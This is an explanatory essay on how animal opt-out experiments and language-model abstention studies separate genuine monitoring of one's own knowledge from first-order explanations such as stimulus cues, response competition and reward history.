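# Tests that separate knowing what one knows from reacting to a hard question, in animals and language models

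## What does it mean to monitor one's own knowledge, and what else could explain the same behavior?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she skips the exam questions she cannot answer and returns to them at the end. Psychologists usually study it in people by asking how sure they are of their answers. Animals cannot say, so comparative psychologists give them tests that let them decline a question. An animal that mostly declines the questions it would have got wrong may be keeping track of what it knows. It may also be reacting to something that makes the question hard, without any access to its own state. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, sometimes decline questions too, and either explanation could apply to them.

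J. David Smith and colleagues published the first animal experiment of this kind in 1995. On each trial, a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua heard a tone and chose between two paddles. One was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz, which played on half the trials, and the other was correct for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. Errors led to a timeout. Once Natua had learned this task, the experimenters added a third paddle, which earned no food but replaced the current trial with an easy one.

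Natua's hearing was very good. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) puts his threshold, the pitch at which he answered "high" and "low" equally often, at about 2,080 Hz. He used the third paddle most near 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, and rarely for tones that were plainly low. On easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the equipment, but near the threshold he slowed down, waggled his head and worked his jaw (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009, *Animal Metacognition*). Observers who did not know which tone had sounded rated these behaviors, and their ratings of hesitation rose and fell with pitch much as his use of the third paddle did.

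The tone discrimination is what psychologists call the primary task, the question that an experimenter can score right or wrong. The third paddle is the opt-out response. In 2009 the psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, set out four things that any laboratory demonstration of metacognition needs:

1. a primary behavior that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency;
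2. variation in that accuracy or efficiency, since otherwise there is nothing for a second behavior to track;
3. a secondary behavior, also observable, from which one can infer monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a question;
4. an explicit check that the two behaviors correlate, so that the skipped questions are the ones the subject would have failed.

The check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by withholding the necessary information on some trials. Natua met the criteria, and by 2009 monkeys and rats had too, though pigeons had not done so reliably. But the criteria establish only that subjects decline more often on harder trials, and several quite different mechanisms could produce this behavior.

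### First-order and second-order

In *Metacognition in animals* (2009), Crystal and Foote distinguish those mechanisms by the representations each requires. A tone produces an internal representation of the tone, which they call primary. Many behaviors need only this. Metacognition also needs a secondary representation that operates on the primary one, as when a person knows that she does not know an answer. They connect this with the philosopher Peter Carruthers's 2008 distinction between "world-directed" and "self-directed" explanations.

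A first-order explanation of opting out appeals only to representations of the world, the strengths of competing responses and the history of rewards. Second-order monitoring means opting out because of a representation of one's own knowledge or uncertainty. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) contrast the first-order thought that the left-hand line is longer with the second-order thought that I am uncertain whether it is longer, which is about a state of mind. Proust (2019) defines a second-order representation more generally as one about a first-order representation and its meaning.

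Some of the dispute in this field comes from a looser use of "metacognition". In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers complains that researchers apply the word both to any process that controls another and to processes that represent another. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody considers it a thought about perception. "Monitoring" is ambiguous in the same way. The brain has a system that scans unattended sights and sounds for anything relevant. Carruthers and Williams point out that this system scans the things seen and heard, and need not represent the fact that someone is seeing or hearing them.

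A first-order explanation need not be simple. Comparative psychologists have traditionally followed Morgan's canon, the rule that one should explain animal behavior at the lowest psychological level that will do. For years, the low-level candidate was associative learning, in which rewards link stimuli to responses. Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions that go well beyond this. They propose that a monkey facing a hard discrimination anticipates that neither answer is likely to be rewarded, and so finds the opt-out response more appealing. On their view, the monkey needs foresight about the world but doesn't have to think about its own thoughts. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe the underlying difficulty as the gap between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. Whether behavior could ever distinguish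 the two remains in dispute.

### What a friend could tell you

Hampton takes a more practical approach and asks what information the subject uses and who else could have used it. Suppose a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You would search your memory for the title. Then suppose a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you will say yes, with good reason, without searching your memory. You are relying on your training, your record with such questions, and what six-year-olds tend to ask. Your friend knows all that too, and could predict your success about as well as you can.

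Confidence about the child's question rests on public information, while confidence about Skinner's book rests on private information. A subject has privileged access when it uses information about itself that an outside observer could not recover from the question. Experimenters can test for this by looking for public information that might have guided a choice and removing it. If the subject still tends to opt out of the questions it would get wrong, private information becomes the more likely explanation.

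An animal can have privileged access to information without second-order monitoring. A monkey that remembers a picture has information that no bystander has, but it could use that memory by following a rule about the screen rather than about its own memory, such as "take the test only if some picture was on the screen". Hampton's distinction can therefore support the claim that an animal drew on its own inner state, but it leaves open whether the animal represented that state as its own.

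### The rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that the subject has learned to decline when it detects a stimulus cue (Hampton's term is environmental cue), a feature of the test that signals difficulty. In Natua's experiment, the hard tones were always the ones just under 2,100 Hz, so Natua could have learned that tones in this range end badly and pressed the third paddle on hearing one. In memory tests, the cue can be the length of the delay or the similarity of the pictures. Even a stray noise or an itch might be a cue, if it regularly spoils performance. Hampton suggested moving the dolphin to a new range, such as 3,100 Hz against 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin with a general sense of its own uncertainty should decline the hard tones there at once, while one that had memorized a band of bad tones would have to learn a new band by trial and error.

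Smith and colleagues replied in 2019 that the band is too narrow for this explanation. They think it very unlikely that any auditory system could hold a separate category for tones an eighth of a semitone below a standard, with about a minute and much other noise between one tone and the next. This seems a fair objection to the idea that Natua had learned a response to a third class of sound. It is weaker against an account in which the two ordinary paddles become less appealing near the threshold, since that account needs no third class.

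Another possibility is that the subject is responding to its own behavior. An animal that does not know what to do tends to be slow and to look back and forth between the options. Smith and colleagues regard Natua's wavering as something like a symptom of uncertainty. Hampton more cautiously interprets hesitation as just what happens when no response is ready. Because hesitation goes with errors, the animal may then learn to decline whenever it hesitates. Such behavioral cues are public in Hampton's sense, since the observers who rated Natua could see them too. One remedy is a prospective judgment, in which the subject must take or decline the test before it appears, when there is nothing yet to hesitate over.

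Response competition can explain the same behavior without any cues. When all the paddles are available at once, the dolphin can press only one. On an easy trial, it is strongly drawn to the correct paddle and presses it. On a hard trial, it is only weakly drawn to "high" or "low", so it presses the third paddle by default, without judging its own uncertainty. Asking for a prospective judgment also rules out this explanation, because the opt-out response and the answers are never available together. So does asking for a judgment after the answer, such as a bet on having been right, though by then the subject can use its own slowness as a cue.

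If competition explains the behavior, a better prize for a correct answer should strengthen the pull to answer straight away. Subias and colleagues review experiments in which apes and macaques could look into tubes for hidden food before choosing one, so looking took the place of opting out. The animals did not look less when the food was more attractive. This is some evidence against competition, although the reviewers warn that animals may simply enjoy looking at good food.

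Rewards can make opt-out responses hard to interpret in two ways. First, immediate feedback can teach an animal to avoid difficult stimuli, a weakness that Smith and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 in their own dolphin experiment. Natua learned the outcome of every trial as soon as it ended. Tones near the threshold brought many timeouts, so he could have come to dislike those tones and used the third paddle to escape them. Second, many experimenters reward the opt-out response directly, a problem that Smith and colleagues pointed out in other groups' work. In Foote and Crystal's experiment with rats, a correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer none and a declined test three. A rat guessing between the two levers would also average three, so it lost nothing by declining when it had no idea. Direct reward can make the opt-out response attractive whatever the stimulus, and a formal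 model with little more than this constant attraction and two competing answers reproduces much of the animal data. Natua's third paddle earned no food, but it did lead to an easy trial.

Experimenters can break the link between particular stimuli and their outcomes by withholding all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, then delivering them out of order. This method is called deferred and rearranged feedback. The table lists it and the other controls alongside the explanations they are meant to exclude.

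| Rival explanation | How it yields opting out on hard trials | Control that should exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus cues tied to particular stimuli | Tones just under 2,100 Hz become a signal to decline | Transfer test: new stimuli or a new task, without retraining |
| Stimulus cues that signal difficulty in general | A long delay or a close resemblance marks a test as hard in many tasks | Separating confidence from difficulty: comparing trials that look equally hard but differ in what the subject knows |
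| Behavioral cues | The subject declines after its own hesitation | Prospective judgment |
| Response competition | No answer has much pull, so the opt-out response wins | Prospective judgment, or a judgment after the answer |
| Reward history | Penalties make hard stimuli aversive, or rewards make opting out attractive | Deferred and rearranged feedback, with no direct reward for opting out |

General signals of difficulty have their own row because a transfer test excludes only the cues that change between tasks. If long delays make tests hard in both the old task and the new one, an animal that has learned to avoid long delays will pass. Hampton judged that stimulus cues, behavioral cues, response competition and introspection could all still explain the dolphin's behavior. He also thought his list of explanations was probably incomplete, which matters because the argument for introspection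 depends on ruling out the alternatives. Subias and colleagues worry that a strict rule against outside cues could exclude some ordinary human metacognition, since people may well use such cues when they judge their own knowledge.

### What differs in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Token probabilities let experimenters measure directly how strongly the text so far prompts each possible answer, which they could not do with Natua. But probabilities spread evenly across the answers do not by themselves represent uncertainty, just as two weak tendencies to press a paddle do not.

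The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterward. As Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, whatever a user supplies later goes into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue, and is gone once the request ends. Researchers have begun to build exceptions, such as the self-editing system in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), but rewards and penalties during a test usually cannot train a model as they trained the dolphin. A model can still learn within the prompt. If the prompt contains worked examples, or a record of earlier answers and their marks, later answers tend to shift to fit. An experimenter can therefore keep feedback out of a test by leaving it out of the prompt.

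Language models also have a reward history like Natua's, but most of it comes from post-training, before the researcher's test begins. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, often by reward, to follow instructions, refuse some requests and admit ignorance in some cases. By the time an outside researcher tests the model, its habits of declining already have a long history of reinforcement, which the researcher usually cannot inspect.

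When a language model writes "I am not sure", the phrase may reflect a habit of writing rather than a check on its own knowledge, because the model learns from people, who write such phrases for many reasons. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts and gave it no post-training. They compared 92 real historical events with 92 invented ones by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model (it is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities). Average perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented events, so the probabilities did separate real events from invented ones. Yet the model expressed doubt more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The team attributes this to a literary convention in the old texts, where a minister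 humbly professes ignorance and then gives a detailed answer. They call the difference in rates only suggestive, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

Post-training then changes how often the phrases appear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes some overconfidence to human raters, who often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so training rewards confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that guessing usually earns a better grade than admitting uncertainty. Developers can reward hedging instead, but a model might then learn to hedge on the kinds of question where raters liked to see it. The kind of question would then be a stimulus cue with a reward history, much like the band of bad tones.

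The phrases a model uses to express uncertainty carry some information about how consistently it would answer, but how much depends on the task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and measuring the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. For GPT-5, the averages from one set of questions predicted the confidence behind the same phrases with a mean error of 0.11 on new questions from that set and 0.26 on other sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of the stability came from the contrast between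 hedging and not hedging at all. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

Researchers also disagree about whether such reports are conclusive for people. Human volunteers who take the same opt-out tests as monkeys often say they opted out because they felt uncertain. Carruthers and Williams accept that the volunteers were uncertain but doubt that this explanation identifies the cause of their choice. They argue that people are practiced at interpreting behavior, including their own, and would give the same explanation if the uncertainty had directly caused them to opt out and they had noticed it only when someone asked.

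## How can a system with no self-monitoring decline the hardest questions?

In 1999 the psychologists Inman and Shettleworth proposed a two-part standard for animal metacognition that shaped most later experiments. First, the animal should decline tests more often as they get harder. Second, it should be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it had to take, and this gap, called the chosen-forced advantage, should widen as the tests get harder. To measure the gap, experimenters mix in forced trials, which the animal cannot decline.

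The second part was meant to detect animals that follow a stimulus cue. Suppose a pigeon has learned to decline memory tests after long delays. It declines more often on hard tests, so it satisfies the first part. But at any one delay it can't tell which tests it would fail, so its accuracy at that delay should be the same on chosen and forced trials. An animal that knows when it has forgotten would decline the tests it was going to fail, which would make it more accurate on chosen trials. Crystal and Foote recount that researchers believed for years that only metacognition could explain this advantage. A rhesus monkey in an experiment by Hampton met both parts of the standard in 2001, and Crystal and Foote's own rats did so in 2007.

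In 2008 Smith and three co-authors published a model that also meets both parts. It contains only a perception of the stimulus and the effects of past rewards.

### A noisy impression and three strengths

The rats heard a noise that lasted between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (under 4 seconds) or long. In the model, a trial runs as follows:

1. The noise produces an impression of its length, which is imprecise. A 3-second noise may seem like 2.5 seconds on one trial and 4.2 on the next. The impressions follow a bell curve around the true length, and the animal has only the impression to go on.
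2. The impression prompts both answers to some degree. "Short" is strongest for impressions near 2 seconds and "long" for impressions near 8. These extremes, called anchors, are the clearest cases and bring the most rewards in training. Away from its anchor, an answer loses strength exponentially: strength = e^(−k × distance from the anchor), where k controls how fast it fades.
3. The opt-out response has the same strength whatever the impression, because it earns three pellets every time.
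4. The strongest of the three responses wins.

The model measures length in 71 levels, each 2% longer than the last, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 18 levels. With k = 0.098 and a flat strength of 0.11, "short" wins for impressions up to about 3.1 seconds and "long" for impressions above about 5.1. In between, both answers are weaker than 0.11, so the opt-out response wins. One can then calculate what the model would do with noises of different lengths (counting any impression beyond an anchor as equal to it):

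| True length | Trials declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds | 22% | 92% | 98% |
| 3.0 seconds | 38% | 80% | 90% |
| 3.6 seconds | 50% | 61% | 67% |

The model declines harder questions more often because more of its impressions fall in the middle range. Declining also improves its accuracy, even though nothing in the model marks an impression as mistaken. On forced trials, for example, the model misjudges the 3-second noise whenever it seems longer than 4 seconds. Most of these mistaken impressions fall just past that boundary, between 4 and 5.1 seconds, where the model opts out if it can. Opting out therefore removes about 69% of the errors but only 30% of the correct answers.

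The advantage grows from 6 points to 10 and then shrinks, because very close to 4 seconds even a chosen answer is little better than a guess. An observer who deliberately declined whenever the length seemed uncertain, with the same cut-offs at 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, would produce the same table as the response-strength model. Smith and his co-authors simulated such an observer and then fitted the response-strength model to the results. The model's results differed from the observer's by less than half a percentage point on average, about as much as two runs of the same simulation differ.

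The model least explains why the flat strength of declining should lie below the strengths of the answers for easy noises and above them for hard ones. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, derive a similar pattern from expected food. If an impression makes the better answer correct with probability p, answering earns 6p pellets on average and declining earns 3. Even a guess averages 3, so a rat that maximized pellets would never need to decline. But many animals are averse to risk and prefer a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average. Jozefowiez and colleagues represent this by giving n pellets a subjective value of n^c, with c below 1. Their best fit to the rats was c = 0.46, and at that value three certain pellets are worth more than the gamble whenever p is below about 73%.

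This model also meets both parts of the standard. However, it predicts a chosen-forced advantage at every length, while the rats had one only for the most difficult noises. This mismatch counts against the model as a full account of the rats, but it can still serve as a counterexample to the standard. A more serious objection is that p looks very much like confidence. In the model, though, p is only an expectation of how much food an answer to this kind of noise will bring, which is an expectation about the world. It is close to the foresight that Carruthers and Williams attribute to monkeys.

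### From sounds to memories

Crystal and Foote argue that a model built on the length of a noise also applies to memory, where the animal has nothing left to hear or see. In Hampton's experiment, a monkey saw a picture and waited for between 12.5 and 200 seconds. It then chose between taking a test, in which it had to pick out the picture from a set of four for a peanut, and declining for a less attractive pellet. Crystal and Foote replace the length of the noise with the fading of a memory trace. As the trace fades, the memory response weakens while the tendency to decline stays constant, so after a long enough delay the tendency to decline is stronger.

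Hampton also included trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys tended to decline them. Crystal and Foote's account can explain this without the natural assumption that the monkeys noticed the absence of a memory. On this account, the most recent trace on such a trial is left over from the trial before. It has had so long to fade that it is weaker than the tendency to decline, as on other declined trials.

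In a 2009 review, Smith and colleagues objected to treating a memory like a tone. These experiments reused the same few pictures as both right and wrong choices, so no picture could signal that a test was hard. Only the state of the monkey's memory could do that, and they concluded that the animals were, in a limited sense, monitoring their memories. Crystal and Foote answered that every representation is internal, including that of a tone. If using a memory trace were enough for metacognition, an animal that just picked the right picture would be metacognitive too. Their argument seems logically right to me, but it doesn't establish that the monkeys used their memories without monitoring them.

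 Crystal and Foote offer a sketch of how the strengths might cross, not a fit to the monkeys' data.

Jozefowiez and colleagues simulated a memory test by assuming that a remembered stimulus becomes less precise over time. The simulated opt-out rate rose with the delay at first but later fell, because very imprecise memories are spread so widely that few of them land in the middle range where the model opts out. The monkeys' rate kept rising. The model matched their pattern only after the team also let the expected food depend on the length of the delay, which is a stimulus cue available to any animal that can track time. A first-order account of the memory results therefore needs either Crystal and Foote's assumption that the response itself weakens with time or the length of the delay as a cue.

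### The same pattern in a language model

Response competition can arise in a language model just as easily. The following is an illustration with invented scores, not a measurement. Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a score. The softmax rule converts scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that a question has two possible answers. The correct one has a score of d/2 and the wrong one −d/2, so d measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer. A third option, "pass", always has a score of 0.5. Then:

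chance of passing = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The system passes about 45% of the time when d = 0, 18% when d = 4 and 3% when d = 8. It therefore passes most often when it has no preference between the answers, as the first part of the standard requires.

Suppose that half the questions have d = 0 and half have d = 4. Without the option to pass, the system gets 50% of the first kind right and 98% of the second, or about 74% overall. With the option, it answers 55% of the first kind and 82% of the second. The second kind therefore makes up a larger share of the questions it answers, which raises its accuracy on answered questions to about 79%.

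The advantage arises a little differently from the rats'. Under softmax, adding "pass" doesn't change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so accuracy at any single value of d stays the same. The whole gain comes from a change in the mix of questions answered. An experimenter who sorted questions by difficulty would still find an advantage that grows with difficulty, as long as each group contained some variety. In an easier group, half with d = 4 and half with d = 8, accuracy would rise only from 99.1% to 99.2%. The system then meets both parts of the standard although nothing in it represents uncertainty, because "pass" becomes likely whenever neither answer has a high score.

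Some real experiments have this layout. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four numbered answers. The models first had to answer, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The team measured each model's confidence by the token probability of its answer in the first phase. This predicted abstention in the second phase far better than the other features they tried, such as the question's subject matter. Measuring confidence beforehand keeps the fifth option from distorting the measurement, but option 5 still competes with options 1 to 4 for probability in the later choice. In the illustration, too, the scores of the two answers predict passing.

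Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on Gemma's internal activity. They compared its activity on 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with its activity on 25 where the margin was small. Adding the difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This is good evidence that the internal pattern affects abstention. But the team had defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the pattern may just strengthen the answers relative to abstaining. Response competition would also explain their finding that the intervention worked mainly by shifting probability between abstaining and answering, and much less by changing how those probabilities led to a choice.

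Another of their findings is harder to explain by competition alone. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence on a ten-point verbal scale. These ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the token probabilities, although they were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Abstention evidently depends on more than a fixed strength for abstaining and the strengths of the four answers. But the extra information need not be second-order, since some kinds of question might both lower the ratings and make option 5 more attractive. Kumaran and colleagues allow that confidence may be a direct by-product of generating an answer, as first-order accounts hold.

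### Asking only whether to answer

Hampton's remedy for response competition is to keep the opt-out response apart from the primary task, and Inman and Shettleworth's experiment with pigeons shows how much this can matter. In the experiment, as described in *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019), a pigeon pecked a picture, waited, and then had to find it among three. A correct choice earned six pellets, an error led to a timeout, and escaping the test earned three pellets. The pigeons used the escape option more after long delays when it appeared together with the three pictures, but not when it appeared before them. Competition among the responses on the screen would explain the difference.

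For a language model, the equivalent is to show the question and accept only "answer" or "pass" as a reply. The model gives its actual answer in a later step, so written answers can't compete with "pass". Researchers have tried this kind of choice in a variant of the Delegate Game, in which a model can hand a question to a teammate.

But a model that has read the question may already have worked out an answer internally, and the strength of that answer could determine whether it answers or passes. In the illustration, "answer" now takes the score of the stronger internal answer, d/2, and "pass" keeps its score of 0.5. The chance of passing becomes about 62% when d = 0, 18% when d = 4 and 3% when d = 8. With the same even mix of d = 0 and d = 4, accuracy on the questions the model chooses to answer rises to about 83%, compared with 74% when it must answer every question. The advantage has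 therefore grown even though the remedy removed the competition between written responses.

The rats, similarly, chose whether to take the test after they had heard the noise but before the two levers became available. Strictly speaking, "short" and "long" therefore never competed with declining as physical responses. The response-strength model applies to the rats only if a tendency toward one of the levers was already present and prompted them to go on to the test. That assumption is plausible, and it shows why the timing of the choice matters less than the information the subject already has when it chooses. According to Subias and colleagues, the advantage of judgments made before a trial is that the subject does not yet have any sensations or cues from that trial, whereas a language model with the full question in its prompt already has such cues.

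### What a good fit shows

The response-strength model is one of a family of signal-detection models, in which an observer places cut-offs, such as those at 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, along a continuum of evidence and responds according to where each impression falls. These models fit the animals' choices well, but Smith and colleagues called it a misconception to conclude, as some researchers had, that the choices must therefore be low-level and associative. They argue that the continuum might be the strength of a conditioned response, a person's conscious certainty, or the intensity of a tip-of-the-tongue feeling. A person who declined questions after careful introspection would fit the same model. The mathematics describes where the cut-offs lie, but nobody knows how an animal or a person sets them.

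So a good fit shows only that a first-order mechanism could have produced the behavior. Crystal and Foote accept that more complex explanations remain possible, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a secondary representation. They want independent evidence for one, meaning results that no first-order model predicts. If a few tasks produced such results, they would be willing to reinterpret the older experiments as metacognition too. Jozefowiez and colleagues wouldn't accept even those results as evidence of metacognition, because a first-order model's failure might mean only that no one has thought of a better one yet. They want a working model of metacognition that fits the data better than its rivals, and in 2009 they knew of none. That demand is fair, but it is hard to meet if both kinds of model can place their cut-offs in the same places.

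Differences between species also test the simpler account. Smith and colleagues point out that pigeons have mostly failed to show the pattern, even though they learn associations very well and experimenters have rewarded them with food for opting out. If rewards and generalization were enough, pigeons should have succeeded. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that pigeons respond so strongly to the length of the delay that it overshadows the fading memory. Pigeons would then opt out more after long delays without becoming more accurate on the tests they choose.

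Smith and colleagues also describe six capuchin monkeys that judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense. The monkeys readily learned a rewarded "middle" response for boxes of intermediate density, but they hardly ever used an unrewarded opt-out response for the same boxes. Smith and colleagues infer that the two responses depend on different mechanisms. The result also fits the response-strength model, in which an unrewarded opt-out response has so little strength that it is weaker than the other responses at every density. But the experimenters then raised the timeout for errors to 90 seconds, which should have made both answers less attractive for the hardest boxes. Five of the six monkeys still ignored the opt-out response. The model fits this second result only if the opt-out response's flat strength was very close to zero.

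## Does opting out carry over to new tasks without retraining?

In a transfer test, the experimenter teaches an animal to opt out on one task, then introduces a new task and checks whether the animal declines the hard trials from the start. It can do so if its opt-out response is tied to uncertainty, but if the response is tied to particular stimuli, the animal must relearn it whenever those stimuli change.

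The more such a test changes, the more alternative explanations it can rule out. Hampton proposed testing Natua on a new range of tones, which would change only the stimuli. Memories of particular pitches would no longer help, but the hard tones would again be the ones that nearly match the standard, and a dolphin could have learned to avoid near-matches. A new task of the same kind, such as judging brightness after judging size, rules out more, although hard trials in both tasks still present things that look alike. Moving from perception to memory removes that cue, because a picture on a screen looks the same whether or not the monkey remembers it.

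### New conditions in a familiar task

The mildest tests keep the task and change only its conditions. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) reports several such tests with six monkeys, and Templer and Hampton published the work in 2012. A monkey watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four cups. A barrier then blocked its view for between 6 and 48 seconds, a delay that Templer set for each monkey so that it would remember on some trials and forget on others. The monkey could then pick a cup or slide open a panel that always hid one raisin. Guessing among the four cups earned half a raisin on average, so a monkey that had forgotten did better with the panel. A third of the trials had no panel.

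The monkeys found the raisins on 80% of the tests they chose and 61% of the tests they had to take. But they did better with the two front cups, and they declined more often when the raisins went under one of the two back cups. When Templer compared chosen and forced tests separately for the front and back cups, neither difference was significant. The monkeys could have gained much of their advantage on chosen tests by declining when the raisins were under a back cup.

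Templer therefore mixed in trials of kinds the monkeys had not met before:

- On some trials nobody hid any raisins, a device that Hampton had used in 2001. The monkeys declined 96% of these tests, compared with 31% of ordinary ones. The difference was already significant in the first session, and two monkeys never took a test of this kind, so they could not have learned how badly it paid.
- On others the delay was 3 or 96 seconds. The monkeys declined fewer than 1% of tests after the short delay and 91% after the long one. Their accuracy on forced tests was 92% and 29%.
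- On others again, the experimenter lifted the cup a second time to show the raisins. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests and 56% of ordinary ones.

The position of the cup cannot explain these results. Nor were the monkeys declining whenever something unusual happened, because the second showing was unusual and they declined less. The delays are weaker evidence of transfer, because the figures pool 20 sessions, in which the monkeys could have learned that taking tests after long waits brought fewer rewards. Templer also checked whether the monkeys chose the tests they were likely to get right after 96 seconds. Two of the six were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose, but one of those two had chosen only a single test. Crystal and Foote's account also predicts much the same behavior on all these trials, because a monkey would be drawn less strongly toward any cup as its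 memory faded.

### From perception to memory

Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) changed the task itself. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, they compared trials that were bound to make monkeys uncertain with trials on which they might know the answer. The monkeys used the uncertain response significantly less when they might know. The team concluded that monkeys can learn a symbol as a general way of indicating uncertainty. The trials differed in whether an answer was available to the monkey, which is closer to knowledge than the fineness of a tone is. But the monkeys could still have been reacting to a visible cue if the two kinds of trial differed in some other respect, such as how familiar the pictures were.

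Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, used bets in place of an opt-out response. Their rhesus macaques had learned on perceptual tasks to bet on their answers after giving them, and they carried this over immediately to a new perceptual task and to a memory task. In the memory task, as described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between two icons. If it chose the high-risk icon, it gained three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for an error. If it chose the low-risk icon, it always gained one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

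If the monkey is right with probability p, the high-risk bet earns 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average, which is more than the one guaranteed token only when p is above two-thirds. A monkey guessing among nine pictures would lose about 2.3 tokens per high-risk bet. The monkeys chose the high-risk icon more often after correct answers than after errors. Response competition cannot directly explain this pattern, because the monkeys bet after they answered.

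A longer series of tests gave more uneven results than these two reports, which suggest that transfer is quick and consistent. The series, described in Brown's 2015 thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, began with 12 monkeys, six of which had taken part in Templer and Hampton's work with the cups. Brown, Templer and Hampton published a later version of this research in 2017.

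In the training task, four circles appeared in the corners of a touchscreen, and the monkey had to touch the target, which was always the same size. The other three circles matched one another and were either larger or smaller than the target. The size difference shrank over five difficulty levels, and at the hardest level all four circles were identical, so the monkey could only guess. A correct answer earned two pellets, and an error led to a timeout. The monkey could instead decline the test by touching a thumbs-down icon, which always earned one pellet. To pass the training stage, a monkey had to decline the hardest tests at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest.

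Eight monkeys managed this. The other four never did, although Brown lengthened the timeouts for monkeys that used the icon poorly, sometimes to as long as four minutes. The eight were more accurate overall on the tests they chose. At any one level of difficulty, though, choosing made no detectable difference to their accuracy, as expected if they were responding only to the difficulty level.

Brown then gave these monkeys five transfer tests, each with a new task. Before each test, the monkeys learned the new task without the opt-out response and reviewed earlier tasks with it. Brown analyzed only the first session in which the opt-out icon appeared with the new task. The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

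| New task | Monkeys | Declining varied with difficulty | More declining at the hardest level than at the easiest | More accurate on chosen than on forced tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Length of an arc | 7 | 0.06 | below 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Memory for a picture, choice made with the test in view | 7 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |
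| Memory for a picture, choice made before the test | 6 | below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

As a group, the monkeys failed the first transfer. On the brightness task, they declined 69% of the tests they could decline, compared with 40% on the size task, and two monkeys declined every one. With those two excluded, declining did vary significantly with difficulty. Brown suggests that the monkeys may have been surprised to see the icon in a new setting, or generally confused. Either explanation might be true, but excluding the two that failed most clearly makes the transfer look better than it was.

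The monkeys met all three measures only on the rotation task, after practicing the response on three earlier tasks. After each transfer session, Brown trained them on the new task until they met the 30-point criterion there too. The series therefore supports the idea that the skill broadens with varied practice. Brown proposes that practice on many tasks weakens the link between the icon and particular stimuli and strengthens its link to a private state common to all the tasks, such as uncertainty. But varied practice would also strengthen the link to any public cue the tasks share. In all four perceptual tasks, for example, the hardest displays contained four identical items, so declining whenever everything looked the same would have worked in every one.

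The monkeys could not have used that rule in the memory task, because it showed the same four clip-art pictures on every trial and the display never looked easier or harder. They still declined far more tests after a 48-second delay than after 0.2 seconds. But the delay was itself a cue, and the monkeys had spent at least 20 sessions on the memory task before the icon appeared, long enough to learn that they earned fewer rewards after long delays. Brown thinks it unlikely that they would switch to a new cue so fast. That seems right if they had to learn from scratch to connect the delay with the icon, but less so if they were already declining whenever a reward looked doubtful.

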